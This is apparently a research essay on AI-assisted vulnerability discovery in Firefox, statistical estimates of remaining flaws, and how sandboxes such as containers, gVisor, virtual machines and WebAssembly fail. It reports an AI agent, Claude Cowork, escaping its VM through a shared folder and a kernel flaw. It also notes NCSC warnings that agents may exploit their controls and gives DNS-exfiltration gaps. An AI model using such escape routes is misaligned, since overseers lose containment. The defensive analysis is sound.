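If Firefox's flaws were running out, the number of fixes should have fallen after April's record of 423. There is no clean monthly series to check this against. Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), from Mozilla's security blog, mentions "hundreds" of vulnerabilities but gives no monthly totals. The next best source is the list of CVE numbers that comes with each update. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) lists 42 for the 16 June update, and Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 154 in August lists 58. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) gives 76 for the end of September, and Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* gives 167 for Firefox 159 in late October.

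| Firefox update | CVE entries | How Mozilla listed the memory errors it found itself |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | 42 | Presumably grouped |
| 18 August 2026 | 58 | Grouped; four entries cover an unstated number of bugs |
| Late September 2026 | 76 | Unclear |
| 27 October 2026 | 167 | One entry per bug |

The change in the last column could explain most of the fourfold rise. Mozilla has stopped grouping these errors and now gives each one its own number, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each update covers less time.

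A fairer comparison for October's 167 is April's 423, which Mozilla also counted bug by bug. Firefox 159 came out only two weeks after Firefox 158, yet it had nearly eight times as many fixes as an average month in 2025. So six months after the surge, searchers were still finding flaws much faster than before it. We can't tell from one of October's releases whether they were finding them more slowly than in April.

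The searchers had also changed. OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 flaws, and Mozilla credited 34 of those to Codex Security, an AI agent that the advisory for the previous release didn't mention. Mozilla's own staff found 102 and independent researchers 24. Thirteen of the flaws would let an attacker escape Firefox's sandbox, and Mozilla found twelve of these. Thirteen is a lot for one fortnightly release, given that the browser had already had half a year of intensive AI searching.

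Some of the bugs found recently are in older code. One of the grouped entries in August covers bugs that were also in a long-support edition of Firefox dating from 2023.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. This method is called **capture and recapture**. Geer proposed using it to estimate the number of flaws in software, with three or more independent teams testing the same target, though the simplest form of the method needs only two teams.

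Suppose both teams search the same version of a program. The first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all N flaws, the share of them that the first team also found, m/n₂, should be close to the first team's share of the total, n₁/N. Solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the teams find 60 and 50 flaws with 10 in common, N is 300. Between them they have found 100 different flaws, so 200 remain.

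The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and they aren't. Suppose the program has 30 easy flaws and 1,470 hard ones. The first team finds 18 of the easy flaws and the second finds 15, with 9 in common. Of the hard flaws, they find 42 and 35, with one in common. The totals are still 60, 50 and 10, so the formula gives 300, but the program has 1,500 flaws and 1,400 of them remain. The easy flaws produce nearly all of the overlap, which makes the teams look much more thorough than they were.

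To put this generally, let p and q be the two teams' chances of finding a given flaw. The formula then gives about

N / (1 + c), where c = cov(p, q) / (mean of p × mean of q)

and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team are easy for the other too. In the example c is 4, so the estimate is a fifth of the true number. If the teams have different specialities, c can be negative and the estimate too high. That can happen with real searchers, since internal teams and outside researchers report significantly different kinds of flaws in both Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, according to Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. For two teams with similar tools, though, an estimate that is too low is the more likely error.

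Spring rejects the method for fuzzing results because it's often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and nobody can count m without knowing that. He also says the formula needs two independent searches, which fuzzing doesn't provide. Readers of Schneier's blog added that searchers normally report the flaws they find and developers then fix them, so a later search can't find them again. The two teams would have to search the same version and compare lists before anyone fixed anything.

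Another reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that how hard a flaw is to find depends on the tools available at the time, and I think this objection is decisive for 2026.

 

An estimate of the total number of flaws based on the overlap between two teams' findings covers only the flaws their methods can find. Two teams using fuzzers on Firefox in 2025 would probably have arrived at a fairly low estimate, because neither could have found many of the flaws that AI models found a few months later.

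### Why the finds tail off so slowly

Another approach is to watch how the rate of discovery changes as searching goes on. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the rate would fall exponentially, and a program would become nearly clean after a reasonable amount of testing. Real programs improve much more slowly. Brady, Anderson and Ball showed in 1999 that after testing for a time t, the failure rate of a large program falls only as about k/t, where k is a constant for that program. (This is Ross Anderson of Cambridge, not the Anderson of the 1972 study.)

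The reason is that some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose testers hit a particular flaw at an average rate λ and fix it when they do. The flaw survives testing for a time t with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate that remains. This contribution is small for easy flaws, which are probably gone, and for very hard ones, which almost never show up. It is largest for flaws with λ close to 1/t. If the program's flaws are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude of difficulty, with k flaws for each factor of e (about 2.7) in λ, the contributions add up to k/t.

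With k = 10, testers should expect a new failure about every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and about every 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours. Each tenfold increase in total testing makes the program ten times more reliable and uncovers about 23 flaws. A finite supply of flaws like this looks much like an endless one over any period that people can observe.

The same law implies that an attacker who uses the defender's methods on the defender's latest version needs about t/k hours to find a new flaw, where t is the defender's total effort in hours. If k is 10 and the defender has put in a million hours, the attacker needs about 100,000. That is real protection against a person. It is weaker against an attacker who can run thousands of AI agents at once, and weaker still against one with a better method, because much of the defender's effort may not help against that method.

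Fuzzing also allows a more direct estimate, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and seen f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new kind is about f₁/n. With a million inputs and 50 kinds seen once, that is 1 in 20,000. The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all.

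The **Good-Turing estimate** doesn't assume that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is a big advantage over capture-recapture. But it predicts only what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running in the same way, and it is less accurate for modern fuzzers because they change their inputs as they learn. Most of the new behaviours a fuzzer finds also aren't vulnerabilities. An attacker who reads the source code isn't drawing from the fuzzer's inputs, so the estimate is of little use for predicting what that attacker will find.

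### Do old programs get safer?

Researchers began testing these ideas on real vulnerabilities in the early 2000s. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla took 1,678 vulnerabilities in widely used programs from a US government index and checked whether people found them more slowly as the programs aged. He found no significant decline in the discovery rate for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 vulnerabilities and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

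If the discovery rate doesn't fall, the supply of flaws is effectively infinite for the life of the product, and others are unlikely to find a flaw that somebody keeps secret. Rescorla claimed only that his data couldn't rule out a rate that doesn't fall. With a few dozen flaws per program and large swings from quarter to quarter, he could easily have missed a real decline.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment criticized the index, whose dates could be wrong by months, and built a better data set. He checked the history of the OpenBSD source code to find when each flaw entered and when a developer fixed it. In thirty months of reports, he counted 39 flaws that were already in version 2.2, released in December 1997. He fitted ten models to the monthly counts, and two matched acceptably. One implied that about 11 flaws remained,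 and the other implied about 4, with an upper limit of 18.

A year later Ozment and Schechter repeated the analysis with more data. They still found a decline, but it started later and was slower than Ozment had thought. This is the best historical evidence that flaws in old code can become scarcer. However, Ozment acknowledges that nobody knows how hard people were looking, so a falling count could mean either fewer flaws or fewer people searching for them.

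A flaw can also remain in the code while the rate of reports falls. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It entered the code around 1999, after version 2.2, so it doesn't contradict Ozment's estimates. But it was there while Ozment and Schechter saw the rate of reports fall, and it stayed for two more decades.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Ozment also looked for rediscovery directly, in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. At least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%, before Microsoft released a patch. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft didn't necessarily credit everyone who reported a vulnerability.

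These numbers also give a rough Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report would concern a new flaw. Microsoft credited a single reporter for each of 168 flaws, two reporters for each of 12 and three for each of 2. That makes 198 reports, so the chance was about 168/198, or 85%. The true chance was probably lower, since a patch stops further reports of the same flaw, but reporters were clearly far from finding all the flaws.

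Later studies had much more data but disagreed about how often flaws are rediscovered. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from several vendors and found that two or more parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%.

Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied a private stock of more than 200 exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. Atefi and colleagues later analysed over 25,000 reports for Chromium and 6,000 for Firefox, up to September 2022. They found that 8.6% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable releases and 9.3% of those in Firefox's had been rediscovered.

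| Study | Material | Share rediscovered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft vulnerabilities | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 4,300 vulnerabilities, several vendors | 15–20% | One year |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 privately held exploits | 5.7% | One year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% | Until the fix, 81 days on average |
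| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% | Until the fix, 74 days on average |

Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the observation period. In the browser data, a fix usually ends the observation after two or three months. Atefi and colleagues fitted curves to the chance that an unfixed flaw is rediscovered in week w, about 0.02 × w^(−0.60) for Chromium and 0.01 × w^(−0.32) for Firefox. Extending these curves from 13 weeks to a year gives a total chance of rediscovery a little under 20% for both browsers, in line with Herr and colleagues. This extrapolation is rough, and because the published coefficients have only one significant digit, the result could be anywhere from about 10% to 27%.

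The RAND figure is lower for a different reason, I suspect mostly selection.

 

Bug reports include many flaws that are easy to find, while a private stock contains flaws that someone chose to keep and that had survived long enough to be in it. In the browser data, Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries clustered in the first few days after a report and then continued at a low rate for a long time. This suggests that a small number of flaws are easy to find and many more may stay hidden for years. An attacker who plans ahead will prefer flaws that are likely to stay hidden, so RAND's rate is probably the better guide to a careful attacker's stock, while the higher rates are probably the better guide to flaws that anyone might come across.

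All these studies predate the AI searches of 2026, and no comparable rate for AI systems seems to be public. Two AI systems with similar training might find the same flaws more often than two people would, but a model can also search far more places than a person, which would reduce the overlap. The evidence so far is anecdotal. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 searched Firefox early in 2026, it found 22 security flaws and 90 other bugs. Some of the less serious ones were the kind fuzzers usually find, but the model also found classes of logic error that fuzzers had missed, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. VulnCheck counted roughly 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's records, which would be about 4% of the company's candidates in November, but some of these may be cases where Anthropic's own models found the same flaw twice.

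Advisories can't show how much different finders' discoveries overlap, because they normally credit each flaw to whoever reported it and don't list everyone who found it. Mozilla, OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate the overlap in an afternoon by comparing their unpublished findings for a single version of Firefox.

### What an attacker keeps

Suppose an attacker holds three secret flaws, any one of which is enough to escape a particular sandbox, and that defenders find and fix a fifth of such flaws each year. If the three losses are independent, the chance that the attacker loses all of them within a year is 0.2³, or 0.8%. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, it is about 0.02%. An owner who relies on other people's bug reports will therefore almost certainly still be exposed to this attacker after a year.

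The defender does better when the attacker needs all three flaws, as in an exploit chain, because fixing any one of them breaks the chain. If each flaw has a loss rate of 20% a year, the chain has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of surviving the year. At a loss rate of 5.7%, the chance is 84%.

After 2026, it is doubtful that flaws are discovered independently of one another, because a new model can find many old flaws in a few weeks, including several from one attacker's stock. Suppose defenders find 90% of the attacker's flaws in one year out of ten, when such a sweep happens, and about 12% in other years. The average is still 20%, but the attacker's chance of losing all three flaws in a given year rises from 0.8% to about 7.5%. This is better for the defender, but the attacker still has more than a 90% chance of keeping at least one.

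The loss rate also depends on whether defenders look for flaws in the same places as attackers. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that patching works even when flaws are dense, provided both sides find the same ones, but achieves little if they find different ones, even when flaws are sparse. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in the two browsers. Their severity and the releases they affected differed significantly from those of the vulnerabilities outside researchers reported, though 55 is too few to support firm conclusions.

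Attackers also replace the flaws they lose. An attacker who finds one new flaw a year and loses a fifth of the stock each year will end up with about five. At RAND's loss rate, the stock would grow to 17 or 18. AI can raise both the number of flaws the attacker finds and the share lost to defenders. If it doubles both in the first example, the stock stays at about five.

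## Which code must be correct for each kind of sandbox to hold?

A secret flaw helps an attacker escape only if it is in code that the sandbox relies on and that the confined program can reach. The amount of such code varies widely between sandboxes. Every container on a Linux machine relies on the kernel, which has about 40 million lines of code. Firecracker, a program from Amazon that runs small virtual machines, had about 50,000 lines in 2020, although it also needs parts of the kernel.

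A program can't normally operate a disk or a network card itself. To open a file or connect to an address, it makes a **system call**, which hands control to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls. Each kind of sandbox changes which code receives the call and what that code can do in response.

The sandboxes below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a tightly filtered process can be safer than a carelessly configured virtual machine. Line counts are also only a rough guide, because the kernel's 40 million lines include drivers for thousands of devices that any one machine lacks.

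### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a program on the ordinary kernel but takes away most of the program's permissions. On Linux, the usual tool is seccomp, a kernel feature that runs a small filter before each system call. The filter can check which call the program is making and the numbers passed with it. It can't safely check a file's name, because the name is stored in the program's own memory, where the program could change it after the check. Designers therefore tend to block the confined process from opening files and have a more privileged process, often called a broker, open them on request.

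When a Firefox process that runs a web page needs a system call that its filter blocks, it sends a message, usually to the parent process, which decides whether to allow the request and makes the call itself. To escape, an attacker who already controls the page's process needs a flaw either in the code that handles these messages or in the kernel code behind the calls that the filter allows.

The bug reports that Mozilla published in 2026 include three such flaws. In two of them, badly timed messages could make the parent process use memory it had already freed. In the third, the parent could mistake a number from the page's process for a pointer to an object. Mozilla says that fuzzers rarely find such flaws, and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

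A broker can also fail without a memory error. In March 2025, researchers at the security company Kaspersky caught attackers using a zero-day in Chrome on Windows. A logic error let the confined process obtain a handle (a reference to something the operating system controls) that gave it more access than it should have had. Mozilla then found a similar mistake in Firefox and fixed it within days.

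### Containers

When a program in a container opens a file, its system call goes to the host's kernel, just as it would without the container. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several security catalogues, the kernel gives each container its own isolated file system, network stack, and sets of process and user IDs. The kernel looks up file names from the container's own root directory, so the program can't reach files on the host. The same kernel also handles network connections, using the container's own addresses and routing rules.

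So the kernel both handles the program's requests and keeps the program separate from everything else. An attacker who takes control of the kernel through a memory error, even one in code unrelated to containers, can bypass all the separate views.

A system-call filter reduces this risk, but ordinary software needs most of the calls. Docker, the best-known container tool, blocks only about 44 by default. Which calls a filter allows can matter more than how many it allows. Google reported in 2023 that 60% of the exploits submitted to one of its kernel reward programmes had used io_uring, a fairly new kernel interface for fast input and output. Google then restricted or disabled io_uring in several of its products.

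A kernel flaw reported in 2022 let researchers escape from containers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Kernel code for setting up file systems miscalculated a length, which allowed a program to write past the end of a buffer. Docker's default filter blocked a system call that the attack normally needed, but Kubernetes didn't apply a filter by default.

A container relies on other code besides the kernel. In January 2024, researchers at Snyk disclosed a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers on most Linux systems. Runc accidentally left a new container with an open reference to a directory on the host, and a program could use it to reach the host's other files even though the kernel was working correctly. Of the 18 tasks in the container tests by Marchand and colleagues, six attack the kernel, eight involve the runtime (tools like runc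 and their settings), and four involve the orchestration software that manages groups of containers.

### A second kernel in user space

Google's gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process on the host. The Sentry implements files, memory management and networking itself, in a few hundred thousand lines of Go, a memory-safe language.

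In the original design, a request for a file outside the Sentry's own memory goes to a separate helper process, which opens the file only if the sandbox's settings allow it. Newer versions usually let the Sentry itself open files in directories the helper has handed over, because this is faster. The Sentry's own code builds network packets and gives them to the host to send.

The Sentry relies on the host for some operations, so it makes some system calls to the host through a strict filter. According to 2019 figures from Google's engineers and outside researchers, it supported more than 200 of Linux's system calls while using only about 55 to 70 of the host's. An attacker will usually need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to reach the host.

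This arrangement can make a host kernel flaw useless to the attacker. In 2020, a memory error in Linux's handling of raw network packets made it possible to escape from ordinary containers. A program in gVisor couldn't reach the flawed code, because the Sentry handles raw packets itself.

The second barrier, gVisor's system call filter, has also had mistakes. In 2018, it allowed a system call for renaming files, so an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry could have renamed files on the host. Few complete escapes from gVisor are public, but this may be weak evidence that it is secure, because researchers have spent much less time on it than on Linux.

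### Full virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, the guest, on simulated hardware. The program's system call goes to the guest's own kernel. To read a file, the guest kernel finds where the data is on a simulated disk and sends that disk a read command. The processor then stops running the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. Code that simulates the disk reads the data, often from one large file on the host that holds the disk's contents, and passes it back to the guest. Similarly, a network request ends up as a packet on a simulated network card.

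This interface is much narrower than a kernel's. The guest can request block 5,000 of its own disk, but it has no command for opening a file on the host by name. Operating system kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors, according to MITRE. *OS security 2*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, gives the usual argument that a hypervisor can be much smaller than an operating system and therefore easier to review and secure, but appears to question it by adding "right???"

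The hypervisor is often only a small part of the code that must be correct for a virtual machine to contain an attacker. On Linux, the part inside the kernel is KVM, which Amazon's engineers put at about 120,000 lines in 2020. KVM often works with QEMU, which simulates the virtual machine's devices and had more than 1.4 million lines of C. QEMU is so large because it simulates decades of hardware, and each simulated device has to process commands from a guest that may be hostile.

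In 2015, a security researcher found a memory error that had been in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller since 2004. A guest could use the flaw to write past the end of a buffer in the host's QEMU process, in many setups even if the owner had never given the virtual machine a floppy drive.

VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies use in their data centres, gives some idea of how often such flaws turn up. Broadcom, which owns VMware, published at least twelve in 2024 and 2025 that could help an attacker get from a guest to the host:

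| Type of flaw in ESXi, 2024–2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Memory errors in simulated USB, storage or network devices, or in the guest–host message channel | 7 |
| Memory errors that help an attacker out of the sandbox around the virtual machine's host process | 2 |
| Leaks of host memory to the guest | 3 |

Most of these flaws wouldn't be enough alone, because ESXi runs each virtual machine in a host process with its own sandbox, and an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another exploit. Attackers had such a chain of exploits in March 2025, when Broadcom announced that they were probably already using three of the flaws, one from each row of the table. The security company Huntress later found a toolkit for escaping ESXi, and traces suggest that someone began building it about a year before the fixes.

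Twelve flaws in two years is far fewer than the thousands of CVEs for the Linux kernel, but the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, and Broadcom doesn't. The twelve also date from before the large AI searches of 2026.

### A virtual machine with a shared folder

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI agent Claude Cowork reportedly escaped a virtual machine without using any flaw in the hypervisor. Cowork works with a user's files, and its local mode on Macs runs commands inside a Linux virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder and sent the agent a short message, after which it escaped and could read and write files across the Mac.

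The virtual machine shared the host's file system through a writable connection meant only for the guest's administrator. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let an ordinary user inside the guest become its administrator. After that, the agent could reach everything the logged-in Mac user could.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* wrongly calls the flaw a zero-day. According to both its own text and TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, the kernel's developers fixed the flaw in mid-June. When Accomplish AI announced its findings on 23 July, the flaw was already known, but the guest hadn't received the patch. The press accounts all rely on Accomplish AI, including for its estimate that about 500,000 users were exposed. SC Media UK adds that Anthropic has since made cloud execution the default but that people who run the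 agent locally remain exposed.

A virtual machine normally protects the host even if an attacker fully controls the guest's kernel. The shared connection removed that advantage, because the guest's kernel alone now kept the agent away from the Mac's files. In effect, the designers had put the whole Linux kernel back into the trusted computing base. The Edinburgh lecture lists this kind of problem, "trouble at the interface", among the challenges of virtualization, since people still need to share data between machines.

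### Small virtual machines

Firecracker keeps the separate guest kernel but drops most of the simulated hardware. Amazon built it to run customers' short programs on shared computers. The 2020 version simulated little more than a disk, a network card, a text console and a minimal keyboard controller that let the guest reset itself.

When the guest reads from its disk, the guest's kernel writes a description of the request into memory that Firecracker can also read. Firecracker checks the description, reads the data from a file on the host and copies it into the guest's memory. The guest controls every field in the description, so a missing check on an address or a length could let it corrupt Firecracker's memory.

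An attacker who takes over Firecracker is still inside a process sandbox. In the 2020 design, a filter allowed Firecracker only 24 system calls and limited the arguments it could pass to each, whereas QEMU could need up to 270 calls. To escape, the attacker would need a flaw in the kernel code that handles the 24 allowed calls.

KVM is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can let an attacker escape without a flaw in QEMU. In 2021, Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero described such an escape. The kernel checked a value in memory that the guest controlled and then read the value again, so the guest could change it in between. The flaw affected only some versions of Linux, on machines with AMD processors that allowed virtual machines to run other virtual machines inside them. Switching off features like this one when nobody needs them can therefore reduce the risk of an escape.

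### What a memory-safe language removes

Firecracker's developers chose Rust, a memory-safe language. In ordinary Rust code, the program stops if it tries to read or write beyond the end of an array, and the compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it. QEMU's floppy disk flaw would have been very hard to write by accident in such a language.

Writing code in Rust instead of C or C++ can greatly reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. In November 2025, Google's Android team reported that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. The team reported a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines for its C and C++ code. The age of the C and C++ code and the kind of work it does may explain some of this difference, but they can hardly account for a factor of several thousand.

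However, a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs and supervises a guest, can't be entirely memory-safe, because it has to use raw memory addresses to read and write the guest's memory and to deal with hardware. Rust allows this in blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that an address is valid. Java and Python also have ways to bypass memory safety.

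The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a production virtual machine monitor was in an unsafe operation of this kind. Carlini and colleagues say it let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host and could conceivably use it as part of an exploit chain, but the model couldn't produce a working exploit. Anthropic hadn't named the monitor as of July 2026.

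The model's failure is only weak evidence that the flaw can't be exploited. Mythos Preview produced working exploits far more often than an earlier model when both were given the same Firefox flaws, and a better attacker might likewise succeed here. The flaw also had a precedent. In 2019, Firecracker's developers fixed a buffer overflow in the simulated device that carries messages between guest and host, and the overflow is listed in the public CVE entry as potentially exploitable. Still, unsafe blocks normally make up a small part of a Rust program and are easy to find. A reviewer looking for memory errors can start with them, whereas in a C program almost any line that handles memory might be at fault.

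Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in which a program correctly carries out the wrong rule, as with Chrome's overly powerful handle. The Linux kernel beneath Firecracker is still written almost entirely in C.

### Sandboxes enforced by a compiler

WebAssembly is a program format that every major browser can run and that some cloud companies use on their servers. It is hard to rank by strength among sandboxes because the confined code often runs in the same process as the code it must not touch, and the compiler provides most of the separation.

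A WebAssembly program gets one block of memory and refers to positions in it by number, starting at zero. The compiler translates each access into machine code that adds the number to the block's starting address. The compiler also ensures that a number beyond the end of the block causes an error, by inserting a check or relying on a large empty region after the block. A memory bug in the program can still corrupt the program's own data, but it shouldn't affect anything outside the block.

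A WebAssembly program has no instruction for making a system call. To open a file, it must call a function provided by its host, which typically checks that the file is in a permitted directory and then makes the system call. If the host provides no file or network functions, the program can't request access to files or the network. For the sandbox to hold, the compiler, the runtime that loads the program, and the host's functions must therefore all be correct. Cranelift, a compiler that many server-side systems use, has about 200,000 lines of Rust.

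A mistake in the compiler can let a program escape the sandbox. In 2023, Wasmtime's developers disclosed that the runtime's compiler, Cranelift, sometimes generated code that calculated memory addresses wrongly on common Intel and AMD processors. A hostile program could use the bug to read or write memory tens of gigabytes away from its own block. Writing Cranelift in a memory-safe language did not prevent this, because the language's checks don't cover the machine code that Cranelift generates.

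Firefox uses the same idea on a smaller scale. Its RLBox system confines some third-party libraries, such as those that handle fonts and check spelling. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly and then to machine code, so that the library can access only its own memory even though it runs inside a browser process.

The browser still has to use the values the library returns, and an attacker who controls the library can choose them. For example, the library might report that a text is 50 characters long when the memory holding it has room for only 10. RLBox marks every value from the library as "tainted", and the C++ compiler rejects browser code that uses a tainted value without first checking it or explicitly waiving the check. If a value could change between the check and its use, the browser copies it out of the library's memory and checks the copy. RLBox can require programmers to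 write a check, but it cannot verify that the check is adequate.

One of the flaws that Mozilla published in 2026 was an escape from RLBox through a gap in the logic that checks values as they are copied from the untrusted side to the trusted side. Even if the compiler confined every memory access correctly, a hostile library could escape by returning a value that the browser wrongly accepted. If the library was serving a web page, the attacker would usually be in that page's process and would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox.

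### Separate hardware

The strongest option is a separate computer with no connection to anything the owner wants to protect. That computer's own kernel handles the program's file requests, and the program can read every file on the machine without reaching a protected one. Its network requests can't reach anything outside the machine. Even an attacker who takes over the whole computer has no interface through which to attack what the owner wants to protect.

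Few such computers are completely cut off, because people need to install software and collect results. In 2024, the security company ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had stolen files from isolated government computers in Europe. The group infected USB drives that staff carried between those computers and ones with internet access. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, travelled the other way, into isolated computers. It could spread by USB drive, using a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons.

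A **data diode** is a safer way to move data in one direction. It is typically an optical cable with only a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end cannot send anything back over it. Most network protocols depend on replies, so each side needs software that imitates replies or works without them.

Whether a one-way link protects the owner depends on which way the data flows. An inward link lets the owner send documents and updates to the isolated computer, and the program there can't use the link to send anything out. An outward link lets the program deliver results, but those results may contain secrets or an attack on the computer that reads them. The code that processes the results becomes part of the attack surface. That code might be anything from a few hundred lines that accept only numbers to a full office suite.

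### The kinds compared

The table lists the code that most directly handles a request. The sizes for virtual machines are from 2020. The trusted computing base of every software sandbox includes the processor and the host's kernel, even where the confined program can reach little of the kernel.

| Sandbox | Code that handles the request | Rough size | What an escape usually takes |
|---|---|---|---|
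| Process sandbox | Broker process; kernel code behind the allowed calls | Up to millions of lines | One flaw in either |
| Container | Host kernel; container tools set it up | 40 million lines of kernel source, only part of it in use | One flaw in reachable kernel code or in the tools |
| gVisor | Sentry, then a limited part of the host kernel | A few hundred thousand lines, plus that part of the kernel | A flaw in the Sentry and another behind it |
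| Full virtual machine | Guest kernel, then KVM and QEMU | About 1.5 million lines, besides the guest | One flaw in KVM or a simulated device, plus another if the device code has its own sandbox |
| Small virtual machine | Guest kernel, then KVM and Firecracker | About 170,000 lines, besides the guest | One flaw in KVM, or one in Firecracker plus another in the host kernel |
| WebAssembly or RLBox | Compiled checks and the functions the host provides | 200,000 lines for Cranelift, plus the runtime and those functions | One flaw in the compiler, the runtime or a check on values |
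| Separate hardware | The separate computer's own kernel; the receiver's software if there is an outward link | No outside code without a link | A drive or person that crosses the gap, or a flaw in the receiver |

The last column applies to a correctly configured sandbox and an attacker who already runs code inside it but can't use side channels. To escape a virtual machine, this attacker may first need to become the guest's administrator, because ordinary programs often can't send commands directly to the simulated devices.

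### Advice on choosing a boundary

Several companies that build container systems warn against relying on containers alone. Allclair and Kaczorowski wrote for Google in *Exploring container security* (2018) that containers "were not designed to provide a strong security boundary". Microsoft says that Windows containers provide a security boundary only when they run under the Hyper-V hypervisor, not when they share the host's kernel, according to a passage quoted in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022).

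For AI agents that run code, NVIDIA recommends virtualization to keep the sandbox's kernel separate from the host's. It lists small virtual machines, full ones and Kata containers, which put a container inside a lightweight virtual machine. This in effect makes a hypervisor the minimum. The recommendation fits the evidence on ordinary containers, where one flaw in the very large shared kernel can be enough to break out of the sandbox. However, gVisor also provides a separate kernel and doesn't always need a hypervisor.

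The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*), after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. The NCSC says that agents should always run in sandboxes, and it warns that they may find and exploit flaws in the controls around them. It therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*).

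The NCSC's scale for isolating computation runs from no isolation, where an agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. A separate scale for networks has four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access, where the AI model runs locally. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the tools and information the agent needs downloaded in advance.

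The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Centre data centre virtualization report* warns that replacing physical isolation with software equivalents may bring unacceptable risk. It lists misconfiguration, break-ins through the management interface, and conventional attacks on the hypervisor among the greatest practical dangers for a virtualized data centre.

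## How can a sandbox fail when its isolation code is sound?

An attacker can get what the owner wanted to protect even when the kernel and hypervisor work correctly. The owner may have misconfigured the sandbox, or may let the confined program use an outside service that an attacker can take over. A trusted program may act on files that the confined program wrote. Secrets can also leak through the processor's timing.

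### Settings that leave a gap

The writable connection that let Claude Cowork reach a Mac's files was a setting that somebody chose. Other gaps are harder to see, especially in the rules about which websites a program may contact. Before contacting a site, a program usually looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and the lookup normally reaches a server that the name's owner controls. A program can therefore leak data to that owner by including the data in the names it looks up.

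Docker Sandboxes, a tool for isolating untrusted programs, applied the owner's list of permitted sites to web traffic but not to these lookups, according to the vulnerability record OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes another flaw in the same tool. The tool blocked ICMP, the protocol behind "ping", when it first created a sandbox's network, but not after Docker restarted and rebuilt that network. Testing could easily have missed this flaw, because the block worked before a restart.

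Sometimes the vendor and the customer disagree about what a setting is supposed to block. Amazon sells a service that runs code for AI agents, and its "sandbox mode" still allowed DNS lookups. In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust reported that attackers could use these lookups to steal data. Amazon decided that the service was working as intended and told customers who wanted complete isolation to use a different mode, according to The Hacker News (2026). How much an attacker could have stolen depended on the permissions that the customer had given the service.

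Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime had a similar problem. Its documentation said that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but the software didn't turn on network isolation when the list was empty. Anthropic fixed this within three days with a very small code change.

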